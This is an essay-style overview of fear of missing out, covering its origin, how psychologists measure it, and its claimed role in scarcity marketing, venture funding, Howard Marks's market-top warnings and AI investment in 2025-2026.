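# Fear of missing out as a driver of market booms, hype and the AI race

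## What fear of missing out is and how it is measured

Fear of missing out (FOMO) is the worry that others are having rewarding experiences or making gains that one is missing. Psychologists mostly study it as a tendency that is stronger in some people than in others, usually in connection with social media. Investors and journalists use the term more broadly. They say FOMO leads people to buy into rising markets, venture capitalists to rush into deals, and technology companies to spend on artificial intelligence because their rivals are doing so. Whether one emotion can explain all of this behavior depends on what that emotion is and what researchers have measured as FOMO.

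### Where the term comes from

The American investor and speaker Patrick McGinnis writes "I coined the term" in *Media, Speaking, & Partnerships Overview*, a brochure that also offers companies his help in using FOMO to win customers. His claim is fairly good for the abbreviation. *Social Theory at HBS* (McGinnis, 2004) describes classmates who packed a sherry tasting, a dinner, several bars and an after-party into one night. It was a humorous piece for the student newspaper in May 2004, shortly before he left Harvard Business School. He called his classmates' condition FOMO and paired it with FOBO, the fear of a better option, which stopped the same people from committing to any plan.

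Merriam-Webster dates the first known use of *FOMO* to 2004, and Word Spy, a dictionary of new words, lists the Harvard piece as its earliest citation. Word Spy also has a 2004 quotation in which a festival-goer calls FOMO "a disease", so people outside Harvard may already have been using the word.

The full phrase is older. In *Introducing short-term brands* (2000), the Israeli marketing consultant Dan Herman argued that shoppers had come to prefer variety to loyalty, so companies should build some brands to be short-lived. *FOMO's etymology*, by the online culture scholar Joseph Reagle, quotes Herman's description of the motive behind this preference as an "ambition to exhaust all possibilities and the fear of missing out on something". In a statement from his website, which The Internet Patrol reproduces, Herman dates the idea to a focus group in 1996, but his statement is the only evidence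 for that date. Reagle also mentions a 2002 report in which Herman uses the abbreviation, but could find no other source to confirm where the report came from.

In 2014 the journalist Ben Schreckinger investigated the term's origin for *The Home of FOMO* and credited Herman with the first paper. McGinnis did not know that the word had spread and thought Schreckinger's call was a prank. Herman has the better claim to the idea, and McGinnis to the earliest securely dated use of the abbreviation in print. Herman used the idea to explain why people buy things. Psychologists took up McGinnis's meaning, which explained why people go to parties.

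### The 2013 scale

Przybylski, Murayama and colleagues (2013), in *Motivational, emotional, and behavioral correlates of fear of missing out*, defined FOMO as a "pervasive apprehension" that others may be enjoying something rewarding while one is absent. They added that it typically involves a desire to stay continually connected with what others are doing.

Their explanation draws on self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan set out in 1985. It holds that people function well when daily life satisfies three needs: competence (acting effectively on the world), autonomy (acting on one's own initiative) and relatedness (closeness to others). Przybylski and colleagues reasoned that people whose needs are unmet become sensitive to what others are enjoying and fear missing out on it, and that this fear leads them to check social media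 as an easy way of keeping in touch.

To build a measure for testing the idea, they wrote 32 statements, drawing on newspaper articles and an advertising agency's trend reports. They paid 1,013 online workers thirty cents each to rate how true each statement was of them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). The researchers dropped seven statements after a factor analysis, which shows whether answers rise and fall together, as they would if a single trait lay behind them. They then used item response theory, which estimates how well each statement separates people at different levels of the trait, and kept the ten that together did this over the widest range. A person's score is the average of the ten ratings. Typical statements are "I fear my friends have more rewarding experiences than me" and "I get anxious when I don't know what my friends are up to". The answers were consistent with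 one another (Cronbach's alpha, an index with a maximum of 1, was .87), but this does not prove that the ten statements measure a single thing. The statements also describe FOMO as journalists and advertisers had already portrayed it.

The team next gave the scale to a nationally representative sample of 2,079 British adults aged 22 to 65, and then to 87 first-year university students, 62 of whom drove regularly.

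| Sample | What the researchers compared with FOMO | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| British adults | Age | −.37 |
| British adults | Satisfaction of the three needs | −.25 |
| British adults | General mood | −.20 |
| British adults | Life satisfaction | −.17 |
| British adults | Social media use at meals, on waking and before sleep | .40 |
| Students | Facebook use at the same times of day | .41 |
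| Students | Facebook use during lectures | .27 |
| Students who drive | Attention to the phone while driving | .28 |

The figure for age is a plain correlation, and the others are regression coefficients. The −.25 means that, among people of the same age and sex, someone one standard deviation lower in need satisfaction scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in FOMO. These links are modest. Age accounts for roughly 14 per cent of the variation in scores (the square of .37). The average British score was 1.89, just short of "slightly true of me". Young men scored highest, while scores did not differ by sex among older people. The lecture result is weaker evidence than its coefficient suggests, because 64 of the 87 students had not used Facebook in lectures in the past week. Students high in FOMO also reported more pleasant feelings (.31) and more unpleasant ones (.40) while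 using Facebook, which is consistent with people repeatedly checking something they only partly enjoy.

The argument about causes rests on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables a third accounts for. Britons with less satisfied needs used social media somewhat more (a coefficient of −.12). The proposed chain runs from needs to FOMO (−.25) and from FOMO to social media use (.40), and the product of these two coefficients, −.10, is most of that link. With FOMO in the model, the direct link between needs and social media use shrank to .003, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mood and life satisfaction showed the same pattern. Unhappy people used social media more only to the extent that they also had more FOMO.

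These findings are consistent with needs driving fear and fear driving social media use, but also with quite different explanations. Everyone answered all the questions at one time, so the results could look much the same if heavy social media use caused FOMO and FOMO then worsened people's mood, or if an anxious temperament influenced all of them. A mediation model cannot test the causal order, because it assumes one and estimates how strong each step would be. Przybylski and colleagues acknowledged that one-time surveys give only snapshots, and called for experiments.

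### What later studies found

For a decade, few researchers answered that call. Groenestein, Willemsen and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between fear of missing out, digital technology use*, reviewed 106 studies, including four experiments and six studies that measured the same people more than once. Of the 106, 88 used the 2013 scale in full or in part. The studies they cite differ on whether the scale measures one thing or two. Analyses of the Turkish and Spanish translations found a single factor, while those of the Arabic, Italian and Chinese translations found two. In the Arabic version, the two were anxiety and a desire to stay connected.

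The best-replicated finding about FOMO is its link with social media use. *Correlations between social media addiction and anxiety, depression, FoMO, loneliness and self-esteem* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pooled ten studies, with 6,715 students in total, and found a correlation of .41 between FOMO and social media addiction. All ten were one-time surveys, and the studies that could indicate which leads to the other have conflicting results. In the experiments that Groenestein and colleagues describe, 61 people who gave up social media for a week reported less FOMO afterwards, but 127 smartphone users whose phone use the researchers restricted for 72 hours reported more. Increased use among 506 Facebook users was associated with higher FOMO six months later, but in a study that followed 242 adolescents for a year, neither FOMO nor problematic phone use predicted the other.

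Newer work has not settled whether FOMO drives social media use or the reverse. *Caught in the loop*, a 2025 paper on the FOMO and social media addiction cycle, reports that addiction predicts higher FOMO, the opposite of the usual account. Wang, Sun and Li (2025), in *The longitudinal relationship between loneliness and problematic social networking site use*, found that FOMO mediated the link between students' loneliness and their problematic use a year later. But they measured FOMO at the same time as that later use, so the order of those two remains open. Most likely, FOMO and social media use increase each other, though nobody has established by how much.

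The evidence linking FOMO to unmet psychological needs is rather better. Zhao, Ren and Xin (2025), in *The Relationship Between Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction, Fear of Missing Out*, surveyed 750 students at four Chinese universities three times between November 2022 and November 2024. Students whose needs were less satisfied at the start tended to have higher FOMO (−.307), and those whose satisfaction fell faster tended to have faster increases in FOMO (−.365). Because the study tracked changes in the same students, fixed differences between them are a less likely explanation than they would be in a single survey. But satisfaction and FOMO changed over the same two years, and the coefficients do not show which changed first.

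The strongest causal evidence on FOMO concerns its triggers. *Anxiety about the social consequences of missed group experiences* (Rifkin, Chan and Kahn, 2024) reports seven experiments with 5,441 participants. People felt more FOMO about missing an event with a group they valued than one with strangers, and more when the event would bring people closer together. This held even for events that might not be enjoyable, which suggests that the missed fun matters little. Recalling past moments of connection brought temporary relief. In the University of Toronto's *FOMO is about who you're with*, co-author Cindy Chan explains that people worry their absence will weaken their future place in the group.

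It is also uncertain whether FOMO is a stable trait. Groenestein and colleagues cite a correlation of only .55 between the same people's scores six months apart, and weaker correlations over a year. The link with youth looks less secure too, since Washington State University's *Fear of Missing Out impacts people of all ages* reports that loneliness, low self-esteem and low self-compassion were more closely associated with FOMO than age was. If FOMO depends on circumstances, it might surge suddenly across a whole market and help explain a boom, which a fixed trait could not do.

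### From friends to markets

Groenestein and colleagues note that all ten statements in the 2013 scale concern missed social experiences, such as friends having fun, in-jokes and get-togethers. None is about money, prices, a job or a competitor, so we cannot tell from a high score whether someone will buy a share because its price has doubled. Only a company's managers, not the company itself, can fill in the questionnaire.

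Some psychologists have tried to broaden the concept. Dorit Alt added news and commercial information to the original scale, and her definition of FOMO includes missing a profitable investment. Groenestein and colleagues object that such extensions overlap with things researchers already measure under other names, such as a keen interest in news or habitual bargain hunting. In *A threat to loyalty* (2020), Hayran, Anik and Gürhan-Canli showed in laboratory and field studies that FOMO makes people less willing to repeat an experience they are currently having. Herman had made a similar point about brands twenty years earlier. But these findings concern how people choose among experiences, which is a different problem from the one an investor faces in deciding what an asset is worth.

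Use of the term has spread faster than the research on it. McGinnis now offers talks on FOMO in financial markets and on the fear of missing out on AI, and the investor Howard Marks has written about it as a force in overheated markets. They may well be right, but showing this requires evidence about investors and executives, which surveys of students and their phone use can't provide.

### Motives that look the same from outside

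Suppose a share has doubled in a year and a woman who does not own it decides to buy. If she buys because her friends are all making money and she is anxious about being the one left out, her motive is FOMO. She could also place the same order for several other reasons.

Envy is pain at what someone else has. An investor who would feel better on hearing that her colleague's shares had collapsed feels envy, whereas someone with FOMO wants to join the winners and doesn't need them to lose. Greed doesn't depend on seeing others win, so a greedy buyer would want the shares just as much if nobody she knew had heard of them.

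Anticipated regret means choosing now to avoid blaming oneself later. It can influence a choice without any comparison to what other people gain. For example, a man who has played the same lottery numbers for years keeps buying tickets because he can picture those numbers coming up in the week he stops.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, leads many people to refuse a coin toss that would win them £110 or cost them £100. It usually discourages people from entering a risky market, and pushes them in only if they count profit they missed as money lost.

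Herding is copying what others do, whether from emotion, for safety or because their actions seem to carry information. FOMO can cause herding, but people often herd without it. For example, a tourist might calmly pick a full restaurant over the empty one next door, on the sensible guess that the diners know something.

FOMO, envy and regret often occur together. *Fear of missing out, social media influencers*, a 2025 paper on young consumers, cites research in which people high in FOMO were also more envious and overestimated how well others' lives were going. Hayran's experiments, as reported by Groenestein and colleagues, suggest that envy and regret can accompany FOMO but don't always. However, she measured FOMO with a single question about whether people felt they were missing out, which did not mention fear.

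An observer of a boom usually sees the purchase and has to guess at the motive. Two questions narrow the guess.

Someone who would still want a thing if they couldn't see others' gains from it is probably motivated by greed, or by an ordinary judgement that it is worth the price. If they would no longer want it, the motive may be FOMO, envy or herding, and telling FOMO from the other two requires some sign of anxiety about being left out.

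Cases of fear of missing out differ in whether one person's gain leaves less for others. A friend's good evening takes nothing from the person who stayed at home, and a neighbour's profit on a share does not make anyone else poorer. Sellers who announce that stock or time is running out are trying to make buyers believe that they will lose out if others buy first. Sometimes the loss is real, as when a rival firm signs up a customer who will not switch again. The worry is then a fear of falling behind a rival, and it can be well founded.

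## How sellers and fundraisers use the fear of missing out

Sellers who use a scarcity appeal tell buyers that stock or time is running out. *Super Thinking* (2019), a guide to decision-making by Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, and the statistician Lauren McCann, attributes the effect of these appeals to the feeling they produce, the fear of missing out. Sloww's *100+ Mental Models from Super Thinking by Gabriel Weinberg & Lauren McCann* quotes their definition of scarcity, in which the harder an opportunity is to get, the more it interests people, "triggering your fear of missing out (FOMO)".

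Scarcity as a persuasion technique comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose *Influence* is among the books Weinberg and McCann mention. Davies, in *Super Thinking by Gabriel Weinberg and Lauren McCann*, lists their persuasion techniques as reciprocity, commitment, liking, social proof, scarcity and authority. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, lists the same six in its account of Cialdini, with "consistency" in place of commitment. It says scarcity works because people want what is rare and what others don't have, and doesn't mention fear. Weinberg and McCann seem to have kept Cialdini's list and added the newer term "fear of missing out".

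They advise readers to use the six techniques and to watch for other people using them, especially through dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate users for someone else's benefit. *FOMO as a Dark Pattern*, a 2026 course handout on Joseph Reagle's website, lists fake scarcity as one. Sellers can also use FOMO without lying. *How the Overdetermination of Missing-out on Experiences Shapes Consumer Reactions* (He, 2025) gives the example of Booking.com, which emails customers already on holiday to urge them not to miss out on local activities. The thesis also cites research in which people paid more, or were more willing to buy, when they felt FOMO.

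### The cookie-jar experiment

Sales advice on scarcity sometimes cites an experiment with cookies, though not always correctly. In the experiment, reported in *Effects of Supply and Demand on Ratings of Object Value* (Worchel, Lee and Adewole, 1975), each person rated a cookie from a single jar. According to *Scarcity Principle*, a page on the website Changing Minds, people preferred cookies from a jar of two to identical cookies from a jar of ten, which makes it sound as if they compared the jars.

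Their participants were 146 women studying psychology at the University of North Carolina, 12 of whom they later excluded for refusing to eat or being suspicious. Before each woman tasted her cookie, a second experimenter came into the room. In some sessions he swapped her jar of ten for a jar of two, explaining either that his own participants had eaten more than he expected or that he had taken the wrong jar by accident. In others he swapped two for ten, because his participants were eating less than expected or, again, by accident. In the remaining sessions he only checked the supply. The women also heard that either many or few people had still to take part. These are the average ratings from those who heard "many":

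| What happened to the jar | Wish to eat more (1 = very much, 9 = not at all) | Suggested price per pound |
|---|---|---|
| Ten became two because others ate more | 2.25 | 71.5 cents |
| Ten became two by accident | 3.27 | 60.9 cents |
| Two throughout | 4.08 | 45.8 cents |
| Ten throughout | 5.64 | 46.2 cents |
| Two became ten by accident | 6.30 | 45.9 cents |
| Two became ten because others ate less | 7.17 | 37.5 cents |

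The women wanted the cookies most when other people's demand had run down the supply, though they did not think those cookies tasted any better. They also wanted the cookies more when the jar held two from the start than when it held ten, but they did not suggest a significantly higher price. The number of people still to come made no difference to how much they wanted the cookies. Worchel and colleagues suggest that past demand may matter more than possible future demand.

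The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Each group had only 10 to 12 women, and none of them spent money. In a second experiment, with 66 women, the scarcity effects appeared only after the researchers set aside 13 who had guessed its purpose, and even then several differences were not statistically significant. Those 13 tended to give the opposite ratings, liking the cookies least when demand had made them scarce. Thirteen people are too few to establish much, but a scarcity appeal may backfire when a buyer recognises it. A later meta-analysis by the consumer researcher Michael Lynn, which pooled many such studies, did not find that scarcity is reliably more persuasive when demand causes it.

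The experiment also can't confirm that scarcity works through FOMO, because nobody asked the women whether they felt anxious. Worchel and colleagues offered two other explanations. The women may have reasoned that popular cookies must be good, or wanted the cookies more because they were losing the freedom to have them, a response psychologists call reactance.

### Missing one option and feeling the loss of two

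Missing an offer can also feel worse than it should. Weiss and Kivetz (2019) studied what happens when people choose between two attractive options and then fail to use the one they chose. Liad Weiss, a marketing professor at the University of Wisconsin, gives an example in Wisconsin School of Business' *When Or Is More* (2019). A woman receives a single free offer, good for either a play or a concert. A man receives two free offers, one for each, but the events are on the same evening. Both choose the play, then fall ill and stay at home.

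The man and the woman have each lost one evening at the theatre, but the man is likely to feel that he has missed the concert as well. If each event was worth £50 to him, he has lost £50 but may feel as though he has lost £100. Weiss and Kivetz argue that he had imagined enjoying both events because only the clash of dates kept him from having both, whereas the woman was only ever offered one or the other.

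They found this pattern in five studies, but only among people who wanted all the options at once. The scenarios included a trip to Australia on a limited budget and a choice between two follow-up job interviews. Weiss argues that social media makes the pattern more common by showing people many events, any one of which they could attend, but not all.

Buying doesn't necessarily end the discomfort. *Beware of Good Alternatives* (Odermatt, Sisso and colleagues, 2026) found that, in both hypothetical and real choices, people were less happy with what they had chosen when the options they gave up were more valuable. An investor could have backed any one of this year's successful companies but not all of them, and may still count each one she missed as a loss. Nobody in these studies was investing professionally, so this is only a plausible extension of the findings.

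### How a funding round creates urgency

Suppose a start-up wants to raise $100 million from venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies. On Monday the founder tells an investor that the round closes on Friday. Other firms have committed $80 million, and two well-known rivals want the remaining $20 million. The investor would normally spend three weeks calling customers, testing the technology and reading contracts. With four days, she must skip most of those checks or give up the deal.

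Everything the founder said may be true. Founders have good reason to limit a round, since each share they sell reduces their own stake, and they can't negotiate forever. The rivals' interest is also useful information if the rivals have done their own checking. If they faced the same deadline and relied on each other's interest, three offers may be little more evidence than one. The investor can find out how firm the deadline is by asking for another week.

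Some investors in AI start-ups have skipped checks even without a deadline to rush them. In *Is It a Bubble?*, Marks (2025) cites Thinking Machines, a start-up led by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, as an extreme example of speculative behaviour. In July 2025 it raised $2 billion in its first large round, at a valuation of $12 billion, without having released a product. One investor who met Murati called it "the most absurd pitch meeting" because she would not answer questions about what the company would build. By November the company was in early talks to raise more at a valuation of about $50 billion. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, also raised $2 billion in 2025 without a product, at a valuation of $32 billion.

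Marks thinks that people who watch others profit from a new technology eventually buy in because they fear they will keep missing out. That may be true of some investors in these rounds, but the details he gives don't show it. The investor who found the meeting absurd described a lack of information but didn't explain why anyone paid. Murati and Sutskever had both held senior posts at OpenAI, so a calm investor could have decided that their records were worth the price.

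### Why missing a winner can cost more than a failure

Venture capitalists have good reason to fear missing out because a few winners produce most of their returns. For example, a fund that puts $10 million into each of 20 companies can lose everything on 19 of them and still turn $200 million into $500 million if the other returns fifty times the investment. Missing that winner would cost the fund $490 million in profit, 49 times the $10 million it loses on each failure.

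Bob O'Leary, co-chief executive of Marks's firm Oaktree, makes the same argument in Marks's memo. He says an investor who buys shares in enough companies can afford the losers, but only if the eventual winner is among those companies. Early investors in internet search could have bought Lycos and its contemporaries and still missed Google, which came later.

The share price also matters. If competition for the winning company makes its shares five times as expensive, the same $10 million buys a stake one-fifth the size and returns $100 million, and the fund loses half its money even though it found the winner. Rival bidders and tight allocations push up this price, so an investor can be right to fear missing a company and still pay too much for it.

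Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, whom Marks quotes, defend FOMO as "sometimes a healthy instinct" because it draws people and money into experiments that speed up technology. Marks agrees that this produces progress, but he would rather not be one of the investors who lose money funding it.

### The lottery-ticket calculation

Marks uses the chip company Etched to show how large payoffs can justify almost any purchase. Etched raised $120 million in June 2024 to build an AI chip that would compete with Nvidia's. It was betting that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, would remain dominant. Its chief executive, Gavin Uberti, told CNBC that Etched would be the biggest company of all time if transformers remained dominant and would die if they disappeared.

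Marks supposes that success would make Etched worth $1 trillion, a fifth of Nvidia's highest value. He also assumes, for simplicity, that the $120 million bought the whole company. A one-in-1,000 chance of success would then give the investment an expected value of $1 billion, more than eight times the price. Marks calls this "lottery-ticket thinking", because the prize is so large that people seem compelled to play even though they will almost certainly lose.

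At a chance of 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000, the ticket is worth $100 million and loses money on average. The break-even chance is 0.012 per cent, or about one in 8,300 ($120 million divided by $1 trillion). Nobody can estimate a new chip company's prospects that precisely, because there have been too few trillion-dollar companies to work out how often a start-up becomes one. An honest analyst could defend either 0.1 or 0.01 per cent. An investor who is anxious about being left out can therefore justify the bet by choosing the more hopeful guess, without ignoring the arithmetic.

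The break-even chance also depends on the assumption of full ownership. If $120 million bought only 20 per cent of the company, the break-even chance would be five times higher, at 0.06 per cent. Waiting raises it further. For an investor who wants a return of 20 per cent a year, a dollar received in ten years is worth about 16 cents today. With both changes, a 0.1 per cent chance of $1 trillion is worth only about $32 million, so an investment that seemed to be worth eight times its price is worth much less than the investor would pay.

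The calculation also treats every outcome short of $1 trillion as worthless, which is too harsh. If investors owned the whole company, as Marks assumes, a 1 per cent chance that Etched becomes worth $12 billion would cover the $120 million by itself. That chance is easier to judge, because more companies have reached such values. Marks worries that the thought of a trillion dollars stops people from asking whether their probabilities are reasonable. He does not object to calculating expected values, which leading venture capitalists do every day.

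### Telling companies to adopt AI or be left behind

Sellers use hype to put similar pressure on customers. A software company can't plausibly claim to be running out of subscriptions, so its salespeople say that time is short because competitors are already using AI and a company that waits will not catch up. This pitch combines scarcity with social proof, Cialdini's term for taking other people's behaviour as evidence of what to do.

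In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64 per cent said that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. The executives also reported that only about a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. IBM sells AI software and advice on using it, and the first figure helps its sales because hesitant executives learn from it that most of their peers are not waiting. The second figure is somewhat more believable because it is less convenient for IBM. The 64 per cent figure is about "some technologies", though, so it doesn't show how much AI spending the fear of falling behind explains.

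A company's fear of falling behind can be sensible even if AI brings its users no extra profit. Marks asks whether companies will keep what they save by using AI or lose it in price wars. Suppose two firms each make a product for £100 and sell it for £110. AI cuts the cost to £90, both firms adopt it, and competition brings the price down to £100. Each still earns £10 a unit, and their customers get the savings. But a firm that had refused to adopt AI would make nothing at that price, because its costs would still be £100.

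That argument holds only if AI cuts costs and latecomers can't catch up cheaply. If the savings are uncertain and a firm could buy the same software next year, waiting may cost little. A hurried buyer may also forget what else the money could buy. *Opportunity cost neglect*, a meta-analysis of research on this tendency, describes an experiment in which reminding people that their money had other uses cut the share willing to buy from 73 to 37 per cent.

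## Fear of missing out as a sign of a market top

There is no deadline for buying a listed share, so investors who hurry usually do so because the price is rising. Howard Marks has argued for more than twenty years that this hurry is a sign that a market is near its top, when investors stop fearing that they will lose money and start fearing that they will miss out. He makes this claim in his memos to Oaktree's clients, which also contain much of the evidence against it.

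### What Marks thinks investors fear

Oaktree Capital's *The Happy Medium* (2004) gives an early version of this idea, describing how the dot-com bubble ended as "Buy before you miss out" gave way to "Sell before it goes to zero". In *Warning Flags*, Marks (2010) generalised it. Investors risk both losing money and missing opportunities, and they can't eliminate both risks. He thinks that at market extremes most people worry about the wrong one. Before the 2008 crisis they worried about missing gains, even though high prices made losses likely. During the crisis they refused to buy low-rated company bonds yielding 19 per cent, even though the bigger danger was missing the recovery.

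Marks's description of the fear has shifted over the years. In 2010 it was the worry that other people would make more money. Marks (2017), in *There They Go Again . . . Again*, listed the fear of missing out last among nine ingredients of a boom and described it as people's conclusion that staying out would be the greatest mistake. Two months later, Marks (2017), in *Yet Again?*, applied the phrase to investors who already owned expensive shares and would not sell in case they rose further. Marks (2022), in *Bull Market Rhymes*, put it most briefly, writing that "fear of missing out replaces fear of losing money". In *On Bubble Watch*, which Oaktree Capital published in January 2025, he made it one of four signs of a bubble. The others were irrational exuberance, adoration of the companies involved, and the conviction that "there's no price too high".

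Only some of these descriptions match FOMO as psychologists define it. The investor in the 2025 memo who is terrified that her brother-in-law will own the shares and she won't is anxious about being left out. Someone who concludes that staying out is the bigger mistake may not be anxious, and may be right. The owner who holds on for further gains could just be greedy.

### How rising prices spread the fear

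In December 2025, Marks described how people who see the early buyers of something new get rich feel envy and regret, and eventually buy too. Their purchases push the price up, which makes the early buyers richer and deepens the regret of people who still haven't bought. Each round also makes caution look foolish, because everyone who advised waiting has so far been wrong.

Caution can disappear from a market even if nobody changes their mind. In an example from Marks's 2022 memo, a careful lender insists on 8 per cent interest and strong conditions to protect her money. A competitor accepts 7 per cent and fewer conditions, and a third lender, who doesn't want to miss the deal, accepts 6 per cent with no conditions. The borrower takes the third offer, so the first lender makes no loans, although she is as careful as ever.

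Sellers respond to the demand by supplying more of what people are chasing. Promoters organised 59 SPACs, shell companies that raise money before looking for a business to buy, in 2019 and 613 in 2021. By May 2022, SPACs that had completed a purchase since 2020 traded at an average of $5.25, against an issue price of $10.

People who buy last do worst. Marks mentions a technology fund that gained 157 per cent in 2020, lost 23 per cent in 2021 and had lost another 57 per cent by May 2022. An investor who put in $100 at the start of 2020 had $85 left by then, while one who put in $100 at the end of that year, after seeing the gain, had about $33.

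### Marks's record with the signal

In *Taking the Temperature*, Marks (2023) reviewed five market calls he had made since 2000. All five proved right, but he had picked them partly for that reason. Three were recommendations to buy after bad times. The other two were warnings, one about internet shares in January 2000 and one about careless risk-taking from late 2004 to 2007. The second warning was very early. By his figures, the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose roughly another 29 per cent after late 2004, then fell in the crash to 39 per cent below its late-2004 level.

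The five successes do not include his warnings of 2010 and 2017, or the cautionary memos he wrote in 2011, 2012 and 2013, which he admitted in July 2017 had not been right so far. One of the five is his optimism about shares in March 2012, but he published a warning that September. The index returned 16.5 per cent a year from 2012 through 2021, enough to turn $100 into about $460.

The 2017 warning was little better. The S&P 500 stood near 2,480 when he published it and reached 3,386 in February 2020, a gain of about 37 per cent, before falling to 2,237 in the pandemic. Someone who had sold in July 2017 and bought back on the best day would have paid about 10 per cent less than they sold for, after going without dividends for more than two and a half years. Because a virus caused the fall, this hardly supports a theory about investors' feelings.

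Marks would object that he recommended less risk and more caution, and never told anyone to sell. He also called the fear of missing out a sure sign of a bull market (a long rise in prices), not of a top. This is a fair defence, but it makes the claim hard to test, since advice to be somewhat more careful can almost never be shown wrong. He has also changed his account of the period. In September 2017 he wrote that the fear had replaced value discipline, the habit of asking what an asset is worth. In 2022 he wrote that overheated psychology had not driven the rise in shares before the 2020 collapse.

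The fear also appears early in recoveries. Marks writes that most people he met in the spring of 2020 doubted that the market should be rising, and many bought only because cash paid almost nothing. Once prices started to climb, people "were afraid of being left behind" and chased them higher. Investors became optimistic only around the end of the year, when the index was already 68 per cent above its March low. He also saw the fear of missed opportunity return in the spring of 2010, little more than a year after the low of the financial crisis. An investor who took the fear as a reason to sell would have sold near the beginning of both recoveries.

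This is what one would expect if people develop the fear by watching others make money. The fear should then follow any large rise, including a rebound from a crash, so it mostly confirms that prices have gone up. It may also be stronger near tops, but Marks has no measure of its strength. He described his 2017 evidence as anecdotal, and the figures he cites suggest that investors were calm but don't measure whether they felt left out. In July 2017 the VIX, an index of how much investors expect share prices to swing, was at about the lowest level in its 27-year history. In April 2010 a Merrill Lynch survey found that more fund managers wanted companies to invest or pay dividends than to pay down debt.

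In a proper test, researchers would regularly ask investors how anxious they were about missing gains, using statements about money, which the 2013 scale lacks. They could then match the answers to each person's later trades and to later returns. Asking people after a crash why they had bought would be a much weaker test, because they would already know the outcome.

### Buying to keep one's job

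Professional investors have another reason to follow a rising market. Suppose an asset has a 70 per cent chance of rising 15 per cent over a year and a 30 per cent chance of falling 45 per cent. On average it loses 3 per cent (a gain of 10.5 less a loss of 13.5), so a fund manager should prefer cash, even cash that pays nothing. But her employer will dismiss her if she trails her peers by 10 percentage points. Her chance of losing her job depends on what they do:

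| | Peers buy | Peers hold cash |
|---|---|---|
| She buys | 0% | 30% |
| She holds cash | 70% | 0% |

If her peers buy the asset, the fund manager buys it too, knowing that her clients will probably make money but that their expected return is negative. She does this because of career risk, and doesn't have to be excited about the asset or envy anyone who owns it. She also doesn't have to invest the whole fund. With just over a third of it in the asset, she would trail her peers by slightly less than 10 points in a good year, and her clients' expected loss would be only about 1 per cent. If a gap of 3 points were enough to get her dismissed, she would have to invest more than four-fifths.

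Some of what Marks calls fear of missed opportunity looks more like fear of falling behind competitors. He writes that in the years before 2008, people selling new financial products told investors that they would "look out-of-step and fall behind" if a competitor bought the products and did well. Chuck Prince, who ran Citigroup, said that "as long as the music is playing" his bank had to get up and dance. Marks thinks Prince worried about a fall in the supply of money but worried more about losing ground to other lenders. The fear of falling behind is well founded in a business where clients move to whoever did best last year.

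Professionals may also buy because they expect to sell before prices fall. *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble* (2004), by Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel, found that during the dot-com years technology made up a larger part of the shareholdings of the hedge funds studied than of the market as a whole, even though hedge funds are free to bet against shares they consider overpriced. The funds tended to cut their holdings of each share before its price collapsed, so they gained from much of the rise and avoided much of the fall. People panicking about being left out would probably not have sold so well. Tiger Management, a hedge fund group that largely stayed out of technology shares, lost clients while prices rose and announced its closure in March 2000, as the bubble was starting to burst.

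Looking at how managers invest their own savings would help to separate career risk from FOMO. A manager who feared only for her job would buy for the fund but not for herself, whereas one with FOMO would buy for both. Career risk can't explain why private investors buy, since nobody can fire them.

### Who pays for a useful bubble

Even if the fear of missing out leads investors to overpay, society may gain from what their money builds. In their book *Boom*, Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber, who defend FOMO as a healthy instinct, distinguish "mean-reversion bubbles", such as the one in subprime mortgages, which leave the world much as it was, from "inflection bubbles", such as those in railways and the internet, which form around a technology that changes it. They argue that a bubble pays for many experiments at once, including the failures that new technology builds on.

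Marks accepts the distinction but replies that both kinds destroy investors' wealth. Radio and aviation both changed the world, yet radio shares lost 97 per cent of their value in the crash that began in 1929, and aviation shares lost 96 per cent in three years. Marks is asking whether investors get their money back, while Hobart and Huber are asking whether society gains from the spending.

Their argument is strongest when the overbuilt equipment lasts. Railway track and optical fibre were still useful after their first owners went bankrupt, and later owners could buy them cheaply. Marks asks how long AI chips will last before better ones replace them. If they last only a few years, a collapse would leave less behind, though the buildings, power supplies and research would keep some value.

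### AI shares in 2025 and 2026

When Marks checked the market against his four signs of a bubble in January 2025, he did not find one. The S&P 500 had risen 26 per cent in 2023 and 25 per cent in 2024, but he wasn't hearing people say that no price was too high. Shares in Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, cost a little over 30 times its expected annual profit. In his first job, in 1969, he had watched investors pay 60 to 90 times profit for the "Nifty Fifty", the most admired American companies, and lose over 90 per cent in five years.

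A chart from J.P. Morgan worried him more. The S&P 500 cost 22 times expected profits, and investors who had paid about that much between 1988 and 2014 always earned between minus 2 and plus 2 per cent a year over the next decade. The chart has nearly 324 monthly points, but the ten-year periods that follow neighbouring months overlap almost entirely. The data cover fewer than four separate decades, which is weak evidence for a rule.

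By December 2025 Marks had no doubt that investors were exuberant about AI, but he could not say whether they were irrational. Marks (2026), in *AI Hurtles Ahead*, was more optimistic. He thought people were more likely to underestimate the technology than to exaggerate it, and that much of the new computing capacity was meeting existing demand. He drew heavily on a tutorial written by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but pointed out that the tutorial never discussed whether AI assets were reasonably priced. He thought the shares might not even be fairly priced. Phillips (2026), in *Howard Marks*, reports that in June he described buying them as closer to speculation than to analysis.

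Marks nevertheless advised against staying out altogether, because that would "risk missing out on one of the great technological steps forward". He likewise argues in *A Layman Thinks About AI* that investors can't ignore something so important just because it is uncertain. So he treats missing out as a real cost, but objects to letting the fear of it keep investors from considering price.

In October 2026, after AI shares had fallen, Howard Marks told Bloomberg that investors were showing FOMO but that the market was not yet a true bubble. He reasoned that bubbles require investors to be oblivious to the danger, and Wall Street was talking about little else (董, *霍华德·马克斯：如果所有人都在谈论泡沫，那么泡沫可能还没破*; 黃, 2026, *AI類股接連下挫、華爾街頻喊泡沫 投資大師馬克斯不認同：市場少「這一味」*).

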